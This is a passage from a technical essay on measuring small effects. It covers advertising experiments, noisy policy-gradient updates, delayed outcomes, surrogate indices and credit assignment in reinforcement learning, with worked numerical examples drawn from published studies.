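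An earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), describes a representative campaign based on the median retail figures. The advertiser spends 14 cents per person and keeps half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the campaign must raise sales by 35 cents per person. Over the two weeks, customers spend $7 on average, with a standard deviation of $75. With two million users, one million in each group, the standard error is 75 × √(2/1,000,000), or 10.6 cents. The expected *t-statistic* (the effect divided by its standard error) is 3.30. With 200,000 users it is 1.04, and the experiment would miss the effect about three times in four.

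These figures are for detecting whether the ad had any effect, but the advertiser also wants to know whether it made money. The campaign breaks even at 28 cents of extra sales, so the experiment would have to distinguish 35 cents from 28. By the rule above, that takes about 18 million people per group.

In the real experiments, the median confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, an estimated return of 25% is compatible with anything from a 25% loss to a 75% gain. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably tell a 50% return from breaking even. To tell a 10% return from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have to be 61 times larger. The median experiment for financial firms would have to be 1,241 times larger, because very few people open an account and each new customer is worth a lot.

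Measuring sales for longer doesn't necessarily help. Lewis and Rao show that an extra week adds more noise than information if the ad's effect that week is less than about half its average weekly effect so far. If an ad raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, the third week is worth including only if the effect that week is at least 1.75%.

Selection bias also matters more when effects are small. If an ad costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30, the ad breaks even when it persuades one viewer in 6,000. Lewis and Rao calculate that if the people an advertiser targets have a 10% higher baseline purchase rate, the selection effect is about 600 times the ad's own effect. That is correct if "10%" means ten percentage points. If 2% of people would buy anyway and targeted people are a tenth more likely to, the gap is 0.2 percentage points, or 12 times the ad's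 effect. Even this smaller bias would hide the ad's effect, which helps to explain why 5,000 facts per user did not correct the Facebook estimates.

### Noise in a training update

Learning from outcomes runs into the same arithmetic. A common family of training methods, called *policy gradient*, adjusts a model after each batch of n attempts:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x_i)$$

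θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, η is the step size, r_i is the reward from attempt i, and b is a *baseline*, typically the average reward. The last factor is the direction of change in θ that makes action a_i more probable. The update therefore makes actions more probable if their reward was above the baseline and less probable if it was below.

Suppose an agent writes 50 sales emails, one customer buys, and the baseline is 0.02. The email that preceded the sale gets a weight of +0.98 and each of the others gets −0.02. The update strongly reinforces everything in the successful email, including a remark about the weather, even though the customer may have intended to buy before the email arrived. The effects of such coincidences average out only over many sales.

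The size of the problem is easy to calculate if the agent has just two messages and sends each half the time. Let θ be a single number that controls how often it sends B. On average, the sum in the update, divided by n, is δ/4, and its random error is typically σ/(2√n). The ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{\delta/4}{\sigma/(2\sqrt{n})}=\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}$$

For a batch of n customers, the ratio of the expected update to its standard deviation equals the t-statistic of an experiment with n/2 customers per group. If two messages have sales rates of 2% and 2.1%, a batch of 1,000 customers gives a ratio of 0.11, and the update would favour the worse message about 45% of the time. A batch of 627,000 gives a ratio of 2.8, and the update would be wrong about once in 400 times.

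The agent can start updating before it has seen all 627,000 customers. If it takes small steps, the errors of successive updates partly cancel, and 627 batches of 1,000 give about as much information as one large batch. If it takes large steps, chance can push it towards sending A nearly every time, and it will then collect almost no evidence about B. Small steps and large batches are both slow. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reports that its live signal needs large batches.

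### Lucky winners

Statistically significant estimates from an experiment that is too small also exaggerate the true effect. With 200,000 users in Lewis and Rao's representative campaign, an estimate would have to be above about 55 cents to be significant, although the true effect is 35 cents. The significant estimates would average about 76 cents, so an advertiser who believed them would expect a return of around 170% from a campaign that actually returns 25%.

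As in the shop's search over a hundred policies, choosing the candidate with the best measured result exaggerates its benefit, even if the candidates really differ. Suppose a company tries a hundred versions of its sales agent. Their true effects on the purchase rate average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and the company measures each effect with a standard error of 0.2 points. On average, the version with the best result will appear to add 0.56 points but really add 0.11. The company should still choose that version, because no other has a higher expected value, but it should expect only a fifth of the measured gain.

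Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, describe how companies can correct for this using their past experiments. The correction starts from a *prior*, a distribution of plausible effects, which here comes from earlier tests. If past effects have mean m and standard deviation τ, and the new estimate has standard error SE, the best guess at the true effect Δ is

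$$E[\Delta\mid\hat\Delta]=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}^2}\,\hat\Delta+\frac{\text{SE}^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}^2}\,m$$

In the example, the first fraction is 0.01/0.05, or one-fifth. A company without a collection of comparable tests can instead run the winner against the old version on new customers. Developers who train an agent on live rewards and keep the best-scoring snapshot should do the same, because the scores they used to choose it are partly luck.

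### Smaller gains from a better start

Sudijono and colleagues fitted the distribution of effects in each of three testing programmes at Netflix and found that all three were centred near zero. They treat an average effect of zero or below as realistic for mature programmes, where teams have already made the easy improvements.

Small gains are also to be expected because a smooth profit curve is flat at its peak. If profit depends smoothly on a setting such as spending per customer, a policy at a small distance d from the best setting loses an amount proportional to d². A policy half as far away has a quarter as much to gain, and by the sample-size rule, detecting that gain takes sixteen times as many customers. Lewis and Rao similarly point out that the closer two advertising budgets are, the less precisely an experiment can measure the return on the difference.

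This reasoning does not cover a completely new kind of action, which could have a large effect. Sudijono and colleagues cite earlier work showing that if a few ideas have very large effects, a company should split its customers across many small tests. If large effects are very unlikely and customers are few, it should put them all into one test.

### Getting more from each outcome

Some of the noise comes from differences between customers that existed before the experiment. If Y is a customer's spending during the test and X is their spending before it, the analyst can replace Y with

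$$Y-c\,(X-\bar X),\qquad c=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

Average past spending, X, is the same in both groups apart from chance, so adjusting for it doesn't bias the comparison. The adjustment reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²) times the original, where ρ is the correlation between past and present spending. The best-known version is CUPED, which Alex Deng and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2013. They used it to cut the variance by as much as half, and adjusting for past sales cut it by up to 40% in Lewis and Rao's experiments. Halving the variance would reduce the representative campaign's requirement from about 735,000 people per group to 367,000, which is useful but doesn't change the order of magnitude. For a fixed number of people, it would reduce the standard error by only 29%. To make the standard error ten times smaller, past behaviour would have to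 explain 99% of the variation in sales.

In training, a prediction for each customer can also replace the single baseline b. As with the doubly robust estimator, this helps little when outcomes are rare, and it doesn't help for customers with no history.

Larger effects help more, because the required number of outcomes falls with the square of δ. When one retailer in Lewis and Rao's data raised its spending from 11 cents per person in one campaign to 39 cents in a later one, the standard error of the estimated return fell from 57 to 15 percentage points. An agent's developers could likewise test big changes, such as a new sales strategy, before small changes in wording, though an extreme version of a policy may be unprofitable. They could also limit the test to customers who are likely to respond. Halving the number of people improves the t-statistic if it raises the average effect by more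 than 41%, but the result then applies only to those customers.

Pooling weak experiments can provide stronger evidence. Ten campaigns with the same effect and 200,000 users each would together give a t-statistic of 1.04 × √10 = 3.30, the same as one campaign with two million users. But pooling estimates only the average effect. Lewis and Rao warn that when campaigns differ considerably, combining them is less informative and the advertiser must again judge each one separately. They think repeated $500,000 experiments would let some firms learn the average return on their advertising, but probably not which campaigns were good.

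Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015) suggest in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* that automated advertising systems could build up such knowledge by randomizing constantly. A single AI model that works for many companies could do something similar. If a hundred companies each contribute 6,300 customers, and quick replies help all of them equally, the model can learn that from 630,000 customers, which no company could do alone. Sharing would not help the model learn a habit peculiar to one company's customers, and if quick replies annoyed the customers of a few companies, the model could learn the wrong lesson for them. The benefit of sharing therefore depends on how similar the companies' tasks are, which developers would have to measure. More frequent early measurements, such as clicks and replies, also reduce the noise, but they help only if they track the outcome.

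### Does a learner need significance at all?

A company that only wants to make money might object that it doesn't need to prove anything. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, consider a company that tests two versions on some of its N customers and then gives everyone else the version that did better, whether or not the difference is significant. If the versions are equally good, choosing the "wrong" one costs nothing. A large test, meanwhile, gives the worse version to many people and leaves fewer to benefit from the better one. If each version's average profit comes from a normal prior with standard deviation τ, the most profitable number of customers per version is

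$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{N}{4}\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}+\left(\frac{3}{4}\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right)^2}-\frac{3}{4}\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Feit and Berman's first example is a website test with 100,000 visitors, of whom about 68% "convert", meaning they respond as the site wants. They estimated the prior from past tests. The conventional test is large enough to detect a 2% relative improvement.

| Plan | Tested per version | Expected conversions | Chance of choosing the worse version |
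|---|---|---|---|
| No test, random choice | 0 | 68,000 | 50% |
| Conventional test | 18,468 | 69,060 | 3.6% |
| Most profitable test | 2,284 | 69,536 | 10.0% |
| Thompson sampling | Varies | 69,672 | – |
| Perfect knowledge | 0 | 69,693 | 0% |

The small test makes the wrong choice almost three times as often and still earns more. *Thompson sampling* does slightly better by showing each new visitor a version with probability equal to that version's current chance of being the best. This is closer to what a continuously learning agent does.

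I would not rely on the second example, because its prior is implausible. Feit and Berman use figures from Lewis and Rao's experiments and a population of one million, and recommend 11,391 people per group, compared with 4,782,433 for a conventional test. They did not have the ads' measured effects, so they set τ to $4.40, based on how much average sales differed between experiments. That implies a typical difference of about $5 per person between advertising and not advertising, but a successful campaign in the same data raises sales by 35 cents. With a typical difference of 35 cents, their formula gives about 103,000 people per group, and the advertiser would make the wrong choice about a quarter of the time.

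Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, show without using a prior that, with two versions, it is never worth testing on more than a third of the population. The test should be largest when the difference between the versions is tiny compared with the noise. In that case, testing m people raises the chance of picking the better version above 50% by an amount proportional to √m. In a population of N, the remaining N − m people benefit from that choice, so the best test size maximizes (N − m)√m, which peaks at m = N/3. Larger differences require smaller tests. The proof treats the estimated difference as normally distributed, and the limit disappears with three or more versions if some have noisier outcomes than others.

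The objection is correct about what to do with weak evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence any stronger. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers and two messages with sales rates of 2% and 2.1%. If it tests the messages on a third of its customers, it will pick the better one about 58% of the time. Compared with choosing at random, the test gains it about half a sale on average, out of roughly 200.

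Acting on weak evidence is also riskier when most changes are harmful. Sudijono and colleagues show that if past effects average zero and changes cost nothing, a company should adopt any version whose estimate is positive. If past effects have a negative average m, the estimate must exceed −m × SE²/τ². With an average of −0.05 points, a τ of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 points, or one standard error, which is still below the conventional 1.96. Random changes to an agent that already works well probably do harm on average, so its developers should require a larger estimated gain when their measurements are noisier.

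All these calculations assume that the company cares only about the average result and that a bad choice costs no more than the lost sales. Feit and Berman therefore exclude clinical trials and any other decision where deploying the worse option would do serious damage. Their argument applies much better to an agent that chooses email subject lines than to one that chooses drug doses.

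## What can be done when the outcome arrives months later?

The sample sizes in the previous section count customers whose outcomes are already known, but a contract renewal or a five-year survival rate takes months or years to observe. This delay causes three problems. Recent cases look like failures because their outcomes are still pending. Learning is slow, because an agent that must see the result of one change before making the next can make only four changes a year if results take three months. The results may also be out of date by the time they arrive. Statistical methods can correct much of the first problem, but reducing the other two requires an early measurement that predicts the outcome.

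### Outcomes that are still pending

Suppose a shop's agent emails 1,000 customers a day, and those who buy take ten days on average. With the old message, 4% of recipients buy. Ten days ago the agent switched to a new message that will eventually lead 5% to buy. Of the 10,000 people who have received it, 500 will buy, but only about 184 have done so yet. If the agent counts everyone else as a failure, it calculates a sales rate of 1.8% and goes back to the worse message.

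Waiting until every outcome is final removes this bias, but the data will then be old. In a 2020 dataset from Criteo, 58.7% of purchases and other conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread over a long period, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022). If training is delayed 30 days to get complete results, the model misses the latest month of changes.

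Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising*, proposed a way to use recent cases without waiting. His model has two parts: the probability p(x) that a customer in situation x ever buys, and a rate λ(x) that governs how soon buyers do so, where 1/λ is the average delay. A customer who bought after d days and a customer who has not bought after e days then have these probabilities:

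$$\text{bought after } d:\;\; p(x)\,\lambda(x)\,e^{-\lambda(x)d}\qquad\qquad \text{not yet after } e:\;\; 1-p(x)+p(x)\,e^{-\lambda(x)e}$$

The second expression adds the probabilities of the two reasons for seeing no purchase, that the customer will never buy or that they will buy but haven't yet. The analyst fits both parts together by choosing the values that make the whole log most probable. If 5% of customers eventually buy, someone who hasn't bought after one day still has a 4.5% chance of buying, so the model learns little from them. After 30 days the chance is 0.3%, and the model treats the case as a near-certain failure.

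When purchases are rare, this is close to dividing the purchases so far by an adjusted number of recipients. Each recipient is weighted by 1 − e^(−λe), the fraction of eventual purchases that would have arrived by now. The 10,000 recipients then count as about 3,680, which gives a purchase rate of 184/3,680, or 5.0%. This removes the bias, but the shop still has only 184 purchases to learn from instead of 500.

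The correction depends on knowing the delay, and a new action may change it. Suppose only 4% of recipients buy after another message, "offer ends today", but they take five days on average instead of ten. About 227 people buy in the first ten days, and an analyst who assumes the old delay would estimate a rate of 6.2%. Fitting a separate delay for each message helps eventually, but early on there are few late purchases to fit it to. The exponential curve is also a simplification. If 58.7% of conversions came on the first day, the curve would predict 99% within five days, but Criteo's customers took much longer. Later models estimate the shape of the delay distribution from the data.

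### What waiting costs a learner

Theorists measure a learner's losses by its *regret*, the difference between the reward it received and the reward the best fixed choice would have received. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that how much delay increases regret depends on whether the environment stays the same over time.

If each action's average outcome is constant, delay adds to the regret. Suppose an agent has 1,000 customers a day and a 90-day wait, and chooses between two messages, one that sells to 2% of customers and one that sells to 2.1%. It learns nothing for the first 90 days and loses about 45 sales by choosing at random during that time. After that, results arrive as fast as they would without the delay, only three months late. Comparing the messages reliably takes 627,000 customers, which would be 627 days even without the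 delay. The delay extends that to 717 days, so noise is a bigger obstacle here than delay.

If outcomes can change in any way over time, delay multiplies the regret. An agent that makes one decision a day and waits 90 days for each result could rotate among 91 separate learners, so that each one sees the result of its last decision before it acts again. Regret in such problems typically grows with the square root of the number of decisions. Since each learner learns from only one decision in 91, their total regret is √91, or about 9.5, times that of a single learner without delay.

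Most markets lie somewhere between these extremes. The more favourable result also assumes a fixed list of actions. Developers who write each new version of an agent after seeing the last one's results cannot shorten the cycle by adding customers.

### Predicting the outcome from early signs

A *surrogate* is an early measurement used in place of a late outcome. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice gave the classic condition for a valid surrogate: among people with the same surrogate value, knowing which action they received must not help predict the outcome. The action can then affect the outcome only through the surrogate.

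A single early measurement rarely captures a change's full effect on a later outcome. In 2019, the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many early measurements into one prediction of that outcome, called the *surrogate index*. For example, a software company with one-year contracts could use it to estimate, before the contracts end, whether a new setup guide increases renewals.

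1. From past customers whose contracts have ended, the company estimates μ(s, x), the average renewal rate of customers with early behaviour s and background x. To keep the example simple, s is only whether the customer is active after a month. Of the active customers, 70% renewed, and of the inactive ones, 20%.
2. It gives the guide to a random half of its new customers and waits a month. By then 50% of those with the guide are active, compared with 40% of the others.
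3. It fills in each customer's missing outcome with μ(s, x) and compares the averages of the two groups:

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\in\text{guide}}\hat\mu(s_i,x_i)-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\in\text{no guide}}\hat\mu(s_i,x_i)$$

The predicted renewal rate is 45% with the guide and 40% without it, so eleven months before the first renewals, the company expects a gain of five percentage points. The index also leaves out variation in renewals that is unrelated to activity. If the company has plenty of past records, the standard error in this example is about half that of a comparison of real renewals, which would need four times as many customers to be as precise.

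*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind this calculation. The experiment must have no hidden confounding, which randomization ensures. The surrogates must satisfy Prentice's condition, given the background x. The relationship between s, x and the outcome must be the same in the past records as in the experiment (*comparability*). Comparability could fail if a rival cuts its prices after the old contracts end, because fewer active customers may then renew than the records suggest.

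### Better surrogates and worse outcomes

An action can also affect the outcome without going through the surrogate. Suppose the company sends daily reminders instead of a guide. The reminders also raise the active share to 50%, but they annoy people, so only 60% of active customers and 12% of inactive ones renew. The renewal rate falls from 40% to 36%, although the index predicts a rise to 45%. Statisticians call a reversal like this the *surrogate paradox*.

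Medicine's best-known example of a misleading surrogate involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients in whom one of these drugs had worked, and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. According to results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the extra beats that doctors had used as a surrogate for the risk of death.

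The index can also fail when the action affects the outcome only through the surrogate, because a hidden factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, keen customers log in more and also renew more. If active customers' renewal rate is 50 points higher than inactive customers', but logging in causes only ten points of that gap and keenness explains the rest, the setup guide adds one point instead of five. Measuring more surrogates helps capture all of the action's effects, but *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this confounding can remain.

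A company with many past experiments can avoid confounding by customers' keenness if it compares experiments instead of customers. Each experiment has one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome, and because the company assigned customers at random, keenness doesn't systematically influence either. The slope between the two sets of effects then shows how much the outcome changes when an experiment changes the surrogate. In a small experiment, though, chance can put more keen customers in one group, so that both measures rise together and the slope partly reflects keenness again. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) deals with this by splitting the users, so that the errors in the two effects are independent.

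### How well surrogates have worked

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested the index on discounts for newspaper subscribers, with revenue over 18 months as the outcome. After the first month, the index's estimates of the discounts' average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. A policy trained directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy. That makes sense, because a discount reduces revenue immediately and pays off only if the subscriber stays.

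Netflix applied the index to 200 of its past experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that the index's conclusions agreed with those of the full two-month results about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant, so a method that never detected an effect would often agree too. The index was less reliable for choosing which changes to launch. Of the launches it recommended, 79% matched the two-month decision, and it missed 35% of the changes that the two-month results supported. Some of these disagreements are probably due to noise in the two-month results.

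*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants agreed that short-term and long-term effects seldom have opposite signs, and that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals are more interesting. They also found that an early reading of the long-term metric, such as first-week visits when the target is six months of visits, is often hard to beat as a surrogate. In the reversals the paper describes, lower-quality content increased use at first but reduced it later. When Facebook removed some of the quality rules from a random group's feeds, including those against clickbait, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

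The low rate of reversals comes from changes that engineers thought were good ideas. Reversals may be much more common among the actions found by an agent trained to raise a surrogate, because it searches for anything that raises the surrogate, including the equivalent of clickbait. The workshop concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment for learning or checking surrogates.

### Adding the actions back in

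The surrogate index ignores which actions produced the past records. Off-policy evaluation uses the actions but ignores early measurements, and its estimates become very noisy when long-term outcomes are noisy. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two. They split the expected outcome into a part that the surrogate predicts and a remainder that depends on the action, and estimate the value of a target policy π by

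$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi(s_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(s_i\mid x_i)}\bigl(y_i-\hat h(x_i,a_i,s_i)\bigr)+\hat h(x_i,\pi)\right]$$

Here π(s | x) is the probability that the policy leads to surrogate value s in situation x. The model ĥ predicts the remainder, and ĥ(x, π) is its average prediction for the target policy.

The earlier shop recommended 1,000 products at random, and the target policy always recommends one novel. If 10% of customers clicked on what the old policy recommended and 20% click on the novel, the weights are 2 (20%/10%) for customers who clicked and 0.89 (80%/90%) for those who didn't. These weights use every record, whereas weighting by product would give the novel's few records a weight of 1,000 and ignore the rest. Weighting by product category uses the action's features, but this method uses what happened after the action.

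The estimate is unbiased if Prentice's condition holds. Unlike the surrogate index, it is also unbiased if ĥ correctly predicts the differences between actions among users with the same surrogate value, even if ĥ gets the overall level wrong. However, the method needs a log that includes the actions and a good estimate of the weights, and it still assumes comparability. The differences between actions are also hard to predict when there are thousands of actions, because few records show how any one action affects the outcome.

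The researchers tested the method on data from a music streaming experiment in which about four million users received one of three recommendation policies. They used older logs and behaviour in the first week to predict how much users would stream in the third week. The method's squared error was 10% to 16% lower than the surrogate approach's and 8% to 13% lower than the doubly robust estimator's. These gains are modest, and three weeks is a short delay for a test of long-term prediction.

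### Actions that continue after the experiment

Many actions continue after the experiment that tests them ends. A company might test weekly tips for only a month but keep sending them once it adopts them. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, prove that the surrogate index then captures only the effect of tips sent before the company measures the surrogate. The index predicts the rest of the year from past customers, who received no tips.

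Suppose that half of a company's customers are active. Without tips, 80% of active customers stay active each month and 20% of inactive ones become active, so the share stays at 50%. With tips, 90% of active customers stay active, and the share rises to 55% after one month. The index applies the old rates from then on, so it predicts that the gain will vanish within the year. But if the tips continue, about 66% of customers will be active after twelve months.

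Tran and colleagues instead use the experiment to learn how the action changes a customer's state in each period and what each state is worth. They then apply these estimates one period after another to predict the long-term effect, as reinforcement learning does to predict later reward. The method needs no past records or valid surrogate, but it assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the effect doesn't fade, so customers must not tire of the tips. In simulations of a streaming service, it correctly estimated the effect of permanent changes from two periods of data, but it was badly biased when the results depended on a hidden state.

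Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, use past records to predict a new policy's long-term value from its first few days. They assume that patients with the same first few days have the same expected future under the old and new policies, even though treatment continues. In simulators of HIV and sepsis treatment, the first 10% of the steps were enough to identify a new policy as better than the old one. No method can judge a policy from its early steps without some such assumption, because two policies could look identical until a last step that gives a reward of 100 under one and nothing under the other.

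In the most encouraging real example, researchers predicted the lifetime of lithium-ion batteries from their early discharge behaviour, which cut the time needed to compare charging methods from 500 days to 16 (cited in Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024, *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions*). Batteries probably suit this approach because they age by stable physical processes, whereas customers' habits change.

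### Learning while outcomes are incomplete

A learner can use both an early surrogate and the full outcome. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) did this in *Impatient Bandits*, with the aim of recommending podcasts that people would keep listening to over two months. They used a *bandit*, a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. It maintains a probability distribution for each show's eventual success and uses a Bayesian filter to update it with every partial result.

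The filter uses data on earlier shows to learn how early engagement relates to the final result. If the final averages of different shows have a standard deviation of τ, and their correlation with the early averages is ρ, then even perfect knowledge of the early average leaves a variance of

$$\tau^2(1-\rho^2)$$

Suppose people listen to a typical show on 10 days out of 60. Across shows, the final average has a standard deviation of τ = 2 days and a correlation of ρ = 0.8 with the early average. A new show whose early average is one standard deviation above normal then has an expected final average of 11.6 days, with a remaining standard deviation of 1.2 days. The program can therefore recommend the show more often within days and revise its estimate when the complete results arrive, whereas a program trained only on early engagement would not use those results to correct its ranking.

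*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang and Baldwin-McDonald, 2025), a later version of the work, gives a bound on regret that depends on how much information the early signs give about the final result. In a live test on a system with hundreds of millions of users, the method did better than optimizing short-term measures or waiting for the complete outcomes. The method needs comparable past shows to learn from, and the correlation it learns may not hold for an unusual new show.

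### Checking a surrogate before training on it

A common way to check a surrogate is to see whether users who score higher on it also have better outcomes. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) shows that this check can be badly misleading. Its setting is Thumbtack, an online marketplace where a bandit chooses push notifications and the outcome is a conversion within 30 days.

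In a constructed example, five messages have true conversion rates from 10% to 30%, and a surrogate gives the largest bonus to the worst message. The surrogate and the outcome have a correlation of +0.77 across users, because users who convert score higher whichever message they get, but the correlation between their averages across the five messages is −1.0. An agent that maximizes the surrogate therefore always picks the message with a 10% conversion rate, compared with 20% for choosing at random and 30% for the best message.

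Lee and colleagues built this example to contain the reversal, so it can't show how common reversals are. They also produced a reversal from a public dataset of forest types by training a classifier with extra weight on rare types and using its confidence as the surrogate. Even moderate extra weight led to a policy 27% less accurate than always guessing the most common type, although the correlation across individual cases was positive at +0.32.

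In the real deployment, which had five messages, a same-day signal that Thumbtack had used as the reward correlated positively with conversion across users, but its rank correlation with conversion across messages was about −0.8. With only five messages, a rank correlation that negative would occur by chance about one time in fifteen even if the two rankings were unrelated, so Lee and colleagues treat the result as a warning sign rather than proof. Comparing messages is still the right check, because a policy changes only which message people get.

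They also found that two rewards can look equally good offline even when an agent learns faster from one of them. In another simulation, the best choice for every user was the same under both rewards, but one reward was available for every event and the other for only 10% of events. Training on the complete log led to the best policy with either reward, so their offline estimates were tied. When the researchers replayed the log one event at a time, the policy trained on the more frequent reward was ahead by as much as 50 percentage points early on. The offline estimate measures only the policy produced by training on all the data, while a live agent has to make decisions as it learns. On Thumbtack's data, the agent also seemed to learn faster from the more frequent reward, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

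Thumbtack then used the reward that passed these checks in a new test with five messages. The randomized part of the data again suggested that a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or lower after 25 days. But the test had no measurable effect on the overall business result, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the messages being too alike for most users. They did not randomly assign users to agents trained on different rewards and compare eventual conversions, which would settle which reward works better.

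## Which of many earlier actions earned the result?

When an outcome arrives after many actions, the agent still has to work out which of them mattered. Suppose a sales agent sends each customer twenty weekly messages and picks one of two drafts at random each time. After the last message, 25% of customers sign a contract. Only the third message makes a difference, with 30% of customers signing if it mentions the price and 20% if it doesn't. The agent has to learn this from which customers sign.

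### Rewarding every action

The simplest method credits every action in a successful sequence. For a sequence of T actions with total reward R, the policy-gradient update becomes

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_t)$$

A signed contract makes all twenty drafts that the customer received more likely, including the nineteen that did nothing. The method is still correct on average. If the choice at some step has no effect on R, contracts follow both drafts equally often, and the pushes towards each draft cancel. In symbols, R − b then has the same average whichever action the agent takes, and it multiplies a term that averages zero:

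$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The pushes cancel only over many customers. After 100 customers, the expected push towards mentioning the price is about 1.2 times its typical random error. Each of the other nineteen messages gets a purely random push, and the largest of these is usually about 2.1 times the same error. So the agent will usually have changed its behaviour most on a message that made no difference. After 1,000 customers, the push towards mentioning the price is 3.7 times its random error and stands out clearly.

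Part of the noise is easy to remove, because an action can't affect rewards that came before it. The learner can therefore replace R with the *reward-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from step t onwards:

$$G_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T$$

If customers placed an equally unpredictable order every week, this would roughly halve the noise, since the average message would be credited with 10.5 weeks of orders instead of 20. It doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, because every action then has the same reward-to-go. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) compares the method to the fallacy of assuming that whatever follows an action was caused by it.

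### Learning from the next step

A *value function* V(x) estimates the total future reward from situation x. With one, the learner doesn't have to wait for the end of the sequence. Suppose 70% of customers who ask to see a contract go on to sign. If a message moves a customer from an ordinary situation, worth 0.25, to asking for a contract, the agent can credit it with 0.45 immediately. This is *temporal-difference learning*. After each step, the learner calculates how much better or worse things look than expected, and moves its estimate by a fraction α of that difference:

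$$\delta_t=r_t+V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t),\qquad V(x_t)\leftarrow V(x_t)+\alpha\,\delta_t$$

The policy update also uses the difference δ_t in place of R − b. This difference is much less noisy than the final outcome because it replaces everything that might happen later with an average. But any error in V carries over into the update. If the first few customers who asked for a contract all happened to sign, the agent will give too much credit to every message that leads to such a request until more results correct the estimate.

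*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) points out that temporal-difference estimates can stay permanently biased when the agent sees only part of the situation. Suppose a customer's record looks the same in week four whether or not they have seen the price. Its value is 0.25 either way, so δ is zero for both drafts of the third message, and the agent never learns that the price matters. If every action were credited with the final result, the agent would eventually learn the effect.

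Temporal-difference learning can also be slow, because each update passes information back by only one step. On a fixed path of twenty steps that always ends in a reward of 1, with a learning rate of α = 0.1, the estimated value of the first step is 0.002 after 100 runs and only about 0.5 after 200. If α instead shrinks as 1/n, so that the learner takes a plain average of its past estimates, the first step's value takes hundreds of millions of runs to reach 0.5. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the delay.

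Most practical systems use a compromise, TD(λ), which passes each surprise δ back to all the earlier steps, multiplying it by λ for each step. With λ = 0.9, an action twenty steps back gets 12% as much credit as the latest one. As Harutyunyan and colleagues point out, this uses recency as a stand-in for relevance. In the sales example, it would give the most credit to the twentieth message, which does nothing.

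### What discounting does to distant outcomes

Many reinforcement-learning systems also multiply each reward by a factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay, so that a reward k steps away counts as γᵏ. This reduces noise by giving less weight to distant rewards, which vary a lot, but it also changes the agent's objective. With γ = 0.99, an outcome 100 steps away counts for 37% of its real value. For an agent that makes one decision a day, an outcome a year away counts for 2.6%. That agent would reject an action that loses one sale today and brings ten sales a year later, because those ten count for only about a quarter of a sale.

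The discount factor γ applies per step, not per unit of time. With the same γ, an agent that acts a hundred times a day discounts tomorrow's results as heavily as an agent that acts once a day discounts results three months away. A developer who cares about a contract renewal therefore has to set γ very close to 1 and accept the noise. For a result a year away to keep about half its value, the daily agent would need γ = 0.998. Harutyunyan et al. and Arjona-Medina et al. both set γ to 1 in their experiments.

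### The curse of horizon

Long sequences are even harder to handle with old records. The weighting method for single decisions extends to sequences if the analyst multiplies the weights of all the steps:

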